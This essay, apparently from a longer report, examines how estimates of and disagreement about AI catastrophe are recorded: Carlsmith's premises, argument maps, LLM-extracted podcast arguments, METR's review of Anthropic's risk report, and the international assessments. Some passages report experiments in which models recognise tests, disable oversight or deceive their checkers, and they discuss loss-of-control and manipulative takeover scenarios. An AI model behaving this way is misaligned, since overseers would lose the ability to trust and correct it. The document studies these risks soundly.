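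In principle, the remedy is to assign much higher probabilities to later steps. If the first few surprising steps have already happened, the list was probably right about something important, and the remaining steps should look likelier. But people find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Small errors also accumulate. Raising Carlsmith's answers to premises 2 to 5 by ten percentage points each would double the total probability, from 5% to 10%.

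Soares tested the effect on himself. He got 77% using three premises and 69% using quick answers to all six. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave six answers that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

A list of premises can also leave out other routes to the same end:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises) + P(catastrophe although at least one premise is false)

Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because, for example, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. One can also reverse the argument by listing what humanity needs in order to survive. Soares's example lists at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Teshi called this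 style of reasoning "default-failure".

Carlsmith had anticipated part of this. An appendix to the report reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which still multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith admits that this is weak evidence, because by then he was used to the six-premise version. His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. A short argument can still depend on such requirements without listing them, and splitting an argument into more steps can exaggerate them. The survival list also has a weak point, since people might survive with only 15 years to prepare.

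Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for missing routes, because he thinks nearly any story of AI taking power includes great damage and the defeat of humanity. This seems too quick, since participants at a later workshop on the argument described a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, in which a trillion dollars of damage was an unnatural intermediate step.

The objection is a good reason not to quote 5% as "the risk from AI". It matters less for comparisons between people, because Lifland and the engineer answered the same list and any bias in the format affects both of them. It also can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, who were still at 5% and 69% when both used six premises. Organisers can check for the bias with little extra work by also asking for a direct estimate of the conclusion, as Good Judgment did when it asked superforecasters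 whether their direct estimates differed from the product of their premise probabilities.

Vague premises are harder to deal with. One superforecaster gave two different forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The workshop participants found that premise 3 covers very different worlds, including one in which careful developers have safe APS systems and reckless competitors have unsafe ones. Anyone estimating the probability of premise 4 has to imagine all of these worlds and weigh them, so two people who both say 65% may have weighed them quite differently.

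### Maps of the wider debate

An *argument map* can show several routes to the same outcome, which a single chain can't. It is a diagram with claims in boxes and arrows showing which claims bear on which others. If the modeller gives each claim a probability and specifies how it depends on the claims that bear on it, a computer can calculate how changing one probability affects the conclusion.

The most ambitious attempt for AI is the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR). David Manheim introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) as a way to map the main hypotheses and cruxes and later attach numbers to them. It built on a diagram of the debate by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers much more than Carlsmith's six premises. It starts with the analogies people use to think about AI,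 then maps how researchers might build highly capable systems, whether progress would come in jumps, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control.

Such a map helps a newcomer see that a dispute about sudden jumps in ability, for example, affects several later questions. Adding numbers to it proved harder. The interactive model that the project published in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) starts from Carlsmith's six premises rather than the whole map. It includes the reviewers' answers and adds a few general reasons for or against trusting arguments of this kind. Users can enter their own probabilities, choose which reviewers to include and decide how much weight to give each one.

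The modellers hoped to repeat an earlier success with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. By their account, a model helped 20 of 22 organisations, including oil companies and environmental groups, agree on what to do with the platforms after decades of stalemate. But those groups were choosing between a few options for structures that already existed. In the AI risk model, the inputs are the disputed opinions, and the software can only show what follows from them.

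The model's way of showing how much experts differ can also mislead. It fits a separate spread of answers to each premise, and combining these spreads can mix answers from reviewers who disagree about the earlier steps, unless the user selects one reviewer at a time.

Argument maps have not become the normal way to discuss AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes most work on the subject as still mainly qualitative, with disagreement left implicit in stories and scenarios. Part of the reason is that maps take a lot of work to make. The *Preface* to a thesis on automating MTAIR calls the original approach "arduously manual". The thesis uses software to turn written arguments into maps, but its *Discussion* describes how this can go wrong. The software might split a sentence about economic pressure making technical solutions insufficient into one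 claim about technology and another about economics, and lose the connection between them.

### Extracting arguments from podcasts

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) applies automatic extraction to a whole public debate. It first appeared in December 2025 and has since grown to cover 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives.

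Language models first summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left unsaid.

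Next, the models compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, a total of 9,182 pairs. They checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they searched for conflicting premises and separated the *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement. If conflicts arose at random, each premise type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

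| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitions make up the rest.)

Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides mostly disagree about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about present facts or what is desirable. Pessimists tend to see AI as something whose abilities emerge unpredictably, while optimists see it as something people design and can therefore control. Field found a similar divide between people who think of AI as an uncontrollable agent and those who think of it as a controllable tool.

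One objection is that podcast guests rarely spell out their values. Truong and colleagues reply that the models recover unstated premises, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project also traced the dispute to forecasts and causes. The second reply is stronger because the models supplied 42.5% of the value premises themselves. A value that speakers appear to share may therefore be partly a guess about what a reasonable speaker would think.

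The main example compares Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the probability of doom are at opposite ends of the published range. The models found seven disagreements between them. These stem from three questions that are much better than asking for someone's p(doom): whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether people's history of finding countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

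Readers can also check the result, because the full lists of premises accompany the paper. The first root pairs LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malicious people. These premises do not contradict each other, although the two men probably do disagree about whether safety measures can keep up. The models traced four of the other clashes back to this pair.

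To test accuracy, two doctoral students wrote out the arguments in 30 of the summaries and then checked the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments, and they found that the models had missed some. In June 2026, after revisions, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good accuracy, but the students worked from summaries written by language models, so they could not catch mistakes in the summarising. They also checked only the extraction of arguments. The findings depend on later judgments about which premises clash and which clashes are roots, and the students did not test those. A stricter test, following Rapoport's rule, would be to ask LeCun and Yampolskiy whether they recognise their own arguments.

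### When a developer's argument gets an outside review

Some AI companies now write down their arguments that a model is safe enough. Anthropic published a pilot report on the risks from models it had deployed by summer 2025, along with an internal review and an independent review by METR (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). A later case shows why it helps to judge an argument's conclusion separately from its reasons.

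In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in the spring and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think Anthropic's evidence was adequate to establish it.

Much of the dispute was about a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to a step in the reasoning, because AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before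 fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would reveal progress earlier.

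A reader who saw only "METR agrees" or only "METR finds the evidence inadequate" would miss all of this. The distinction matters for the next model because evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research doesn't carry over to a more capable system, whereas a better survey could be repeated. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) accounts for changes Anthropic planned to make. It keeps the objection about AI speeding up research before full automation, and notes that neither the report nor the review applies to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

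These reports do not automatically receive an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but had not done so for the company's August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

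## How do official assessments of AI record disagreement?

Anthropic's risk reports cover only its own models. Governments also want to know what researchers as a whole think about AI, and three groups have recently tried to tell them: the team behind the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel of the United Nations (UN), and the participants in a conference in Singapore. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, chairs the report team, co-chairs the UN panel, and sits on the conference's steering committee.

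### Who decides the wording of the International AI Safety Report?

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after which the UK government commissioned Bengio to lead it. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second, with more than 100 contributors, in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the Chair, Bengio, the final decision on scope, choice of writers and content, down to the wording. About 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, draft the text. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on it, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.

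Under the same rules, the report should say where experts agree, and where and why the wider community disagrees. If the advisory panel can't reach consensus, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This right to dissent resembles the one on committees of the US National Academies, but is weaker. Only members of the advisory panel have it, not the writers and senior advisers, who may know the text better. The rules also don't require a dissenter to give reasons or the Chair to answer them. The government wrote the rules for the first report and planned to review them before later ones. It still pointed readers to the rules in July 2025, when it updated the accompanying notice, so they probably applied to the second report too.

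Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists an appendix of differing views in its table of contents, and the 2026 sections on loss of control and on jobs have no dissenting footnotes. The contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but outsiders can't find out which questions these were or who was on which side. The 2026 edition says only that its contributors differ on some points. Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers, Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers, and Eli Lifland of "AI 2027" was an informal reviewer. People from both camps therefore worked on the text, but readers can't see what any of them wanted to change.

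### Two disputes in the 2026 edition

In the 2026 edition, *loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This table compares how Bengio and colleagues present the disputes about loss of control and about jobs.

| | Loss of control | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One view | AI will never have the necessary abilities, or monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour | The economic effects will be modest, with little change in total employment |
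| The opposing view | Outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible | If AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall a lot |
| Why experts disagree | They expect different abilities, different behaviour and different uses of AI | They disagree about whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear |
| Who holds each view | "Some" experts and "others", with references | "Some" economists and "others", with references |
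| Grade for evidence or confidence | None | None |

The explanations of why experts disagree are the most useful part, because they make the disputes easier to resolve. The section on loss of control examines abilities, behaviour and uses separately, so a sceptic can say which of the three they doubt. This structure is a little like Carlsmith's list of premises, but without the probabilities.

The section's weakness is that it doesn't give the share of experts who hold each view. "Some experts" could be 5% of the field or 95%. The section cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophe is implausible, but the number of works cited doesn't show how many experts agree with them. It also gives no probabilities. The same edition uses forecasts of AI's abilities from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has also collected forecasts of catastrophe.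 Printing the range of those forecasts would be much more useful to a minister than the statement that opinion "varies greatly".

The two views on jobs may not conflict. The pessimistic one applies only if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks, and an economist who expects modest effects could accept that but doubt that AI will get there. National studies in the US and Denmark found no relationship between AI and total employment, while other studies found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. These results are compatible because a small group can lose work without visibly changing the total. More data on young workers could settle this part of the dispute fairly soon, but would be weak evidence about a future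 in which AI can do almost everything.

The assessment uses phrases such as "early evidence" and "growing experimental evidence" instead of grades, and ends its discussion of each risk with the gaps in what researchers know. For loss of control, it concludes that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of today's AI would develop into a real risk. That conclusion is clear and honest, but the phrases have no fixed meaning, so readers can't tell whether "early" evidence about jobs is stronger or weaker than "growing" evidence about deception.

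### What changed between the editions

The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The evidence is thinnest on these risks, so a system for grading it would be even more useful than before.

It also lists what has changed since the first edition. For example, models have become better at planning and at recognising when someone is testing them, and the national studies of employment have appeared. These updates cover evidence but not opinions, so readers cannot tell whether any sceptic became more worried after seeing the new experiments or any concerned expert was reassured.

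The 2025 edition has one good example of how to record a change of mind. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a short note explaining that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. The note states who had been wrong, about what, and which result changed their mind. The senior advisers could each write a similar note for every edition.

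### One finding with grades added

One key finding of the 2026 edition is that current AI systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would make it possible. The table below splits this finding into three claims and adds the forecast that people often draw from them. The grades are illustrative and use the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement, but Bengio and colleagues did not assign them.

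| Claim, on evidence up to December 2025 | Illustrative grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models can sometimes tell that they are being tested | Robust evidence, high agreement (high confidence) | Outside evaluators and AI companies have both found this in experiments |
| In some tests, models disable oversight or deceive the people checking them | Medium evidence, high agreement (medium confidence) | Several experiments show it, but some were artificial, such as telling a model to reach a goal "at all costs" |
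| AI agents can't yet work alone for long enough to escape control | Medium evidence, medium agreement (medium confidence) | Agents reliably fail at longer tasks, but experts disagree about what abilities an escape would require |
| Future systems will undermine human control in real use | Limited evidence, low agreement (no confidence level) | Nobody has observed such systems, and experts disagree about their abilities, behaviour and uses |

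Separating the claims into rows shows that a sceptic and a concerned expert might agree on the first three and disagree only on the last. It also helps readers judge what a new experiment adds. Another laboratory test in which a model deceives its overseers would strengthen the claim in the second row, but might do little to support the fourth. Some decisions need only the better-supported claims. A minister who wants companies to develop tests that models can't recognise can rely on the first row alone.

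Other people might grade these claims differently. For example, someone who thinks the artificial experiments are worthless could lower the second row to "limited evidence", and readers could then see exactly which judgment was in dispute.

### How the UN panel reaches its findings

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel first met in March and published its first findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

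The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. One sentence calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", which presumably should be "unanimous". The report doesn't explain how many members must agree for a broad consensus, how they settled disputes, or whether anyone could publish a dissent, and it contains no minority statement. The 40 members came from very different fields and had only about three months to produce it, so the first full report, due in 2027, may fill some of these gaps.

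The panel handles disagreement about the economy well because it shows both how widely forecasts differ and what the experts disagree about. The forecasts it presents range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages collapse. It also cites a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters, in which most of the experts' disagreement remained even when they all assumed the same rate of AI progress. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how economies will absorb AI, and faster or slower technical progress would not settle it.

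The panel hardly mentions disagreement about loss of control. It states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. The passage doesn't mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible, although the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites, does mention them. The panel's examples of areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and biological weapons, but not loss of control. A minister could easily think that scientists are more certain about losing control of AI than about its effect on jobs.

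The jobs evidence also shows why a traceable account matters. The panel contrasts a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect, and treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues cite an American study that also found no effect on total employment. The contrast may therefore be between young workers and all workers rather than between two countries. If the panel had been required to explain how it drew its conclusion from the studies, a reviewer would have been more likely to notice this possibility.

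### Is the panel independent?

A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They complain that the report presents a "smoothed" consensus even though the panel's mandate is to document disagreement. They add that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. They also object that the panel warns about companies testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from those companies. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the panel itself.

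They ask the panel to publish summaries of its meetings, its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to state its confidence in each finding. They also want members to declare their interests and step aside from subjects where they have a conflict, and donors to pay into a common fund, though they do not accuse anyone of having been captured by industry or governments.

According to the United Nations report, panel members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The panel had full discretion over the content, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to it on substance. These arrangements do not address conflicts of interest, so a member who owns shares in an AI company, or whose laboratory depends on its grants, could keep the promise and still have a reason to favour the company.

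The panel gives long sections to languages, education, child safety and human rights, and only a few paragraphs to loss of control. Tucker and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they argue that frontier AI and catastrophic risk crowd out the harms of existing systems, but they are right that the panel doesn't explain how it chose its topics.

The co-chairs also published a personal message alongside the joint text. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, says that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" are too high. Keeping such statements separate helps readers tell personal views from collective ones. But the official release gave the other 38 members no similar place for their own views, so a member who found the joint text too alarming would have had to say so through the press.

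### Why agreement was easier in Singapore

The third document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out of a two-day conference in May 2026. The more than 100 participants came from 13 countries and included academics, officials, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The writers aimed to set out points of broad consensus. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research proposals, then revised the text over several rounds of comments from the steering committee and the participants.

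Contributors could agree largely because of the document's subject. It covers only technical safety research, not policy research, so American and Chinese companies could contribute without agreeing on how governments should regulate them. It also emphasises "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing what they learn. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

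People can also agree on what to study while disagreeing about what they will find. Suppose one participant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and another at 20%. Both can support better tests of whether models hide dangerous abilities, because the first expects the tests to be reassuring and the second expects them to reveal a problem.

The agreement is limited, because Casper and Mindermann list urgent research in seven policy areas, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety and loss of control, but don't rank them. A government that can afford only two would have to choose, and the old disagreement about probabilities would probably return.

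The document also contains forecasts that go well beyond research priorities. It warns that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years". The UN panel, reporting in the same month, listed the extent of this risk among the things scientists don't yet understand well. The two statements could both be true, since "may be possible" is a weak claim. A hundred experts commented on drafts, but the document doesn't show how many of them agreed with this forecast. A reader who sees the word "Consensus" on the cover might think they had all endorsed it.

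### Should AI have its own IPCC?

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt graded confidence levels, as the IPCC has. The good objections to copying the IPCC apply more to its timetable and approval process than to its vocabulary.

The obvious one is speed. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued for one seven-year IPCC cycle, there would be 12 doublings:

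2^(84/7) = 2^12 = 4,096

One assessment could therefore describe agents that manage half-hour tasks, and the next would have to describe agents that manage tasks about 4,000 times as long. Even a yearly report would soon be out of date, because the United Nations report cites a doubling time of four to seven months, at which task length grows between 3.3 and 8 times in a year.

That rules out a seven-year cycle, but authors can attach a grade to a finding in a yearly report or a short update just as easily. They should date the grade and warn readers which findings are likely to expire. A claim about what AI agents can't do may be wrong within months, while a claim that experts disagree about whether laboratory tests predict real behaviour will probably stay true for longer.

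Company secrecy is harder to deal with. IPCC authors assess published research, which other scientists can usually check. The UN panel reports that government experts mainly see the test data that AI developers choose to share, and that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. "Limited evidence" could mean that nobody has studied a question, or that a company has studied it and not published the results. High agreement could also mislead if companies publish only their reassuring results.

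An AI panel could reduce this problem by stating who produced the evidence for each finding and whether anyone outside the company has replicated it. Bengio and colleagues already put an asterisk beside many references to companies' own work. Such labels would not reveal unpublished results, so assessors also need access to the company's evidence and the right to publish their conclusions.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which may be one reason why so few low-certainty findings reach them. Government pressure could be worse for AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. If every government had to accept every line, either country could hold up a finding that embarrassed its own companies.

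The International AI Safety Report avoids this by giving its Chair the final decision, and the UN panel avoids it by controlling its content. But governments can more easily ignore a finding they never approved. The American position already looks uncertain. The US Department of Commerce had a representative on the advisory panel for the 2025 report, but the list of countries in the 2026 edition doesn't include the United States. The United States also voted against the UN panel.

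The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the UN panel existed, proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could change the report's wording only if two thirds of its members supported each amendment. The council would aim for consensus on the final text and otherwise approve it by the same majority. No single government could weaken a finding by holding out, as it can when everyone has to agree. Two thirds of the council could still weaken a finding, so the scientists would need the right to publish their original wording beside the amended version.

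The existing assessments are at present too closely connected to be good checks on one another, which could otherwise be an advantage of having several instead of one IPCC. Casper helped write both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Mindermann was scientific lead of the first. Both were also lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, which draws on the report. The UN panel cites the report repeatedly, and Bengio has a leading role in all three. Agreement among the three documents is therefore much weaker support for a claim than agreement among three separate groups would be.
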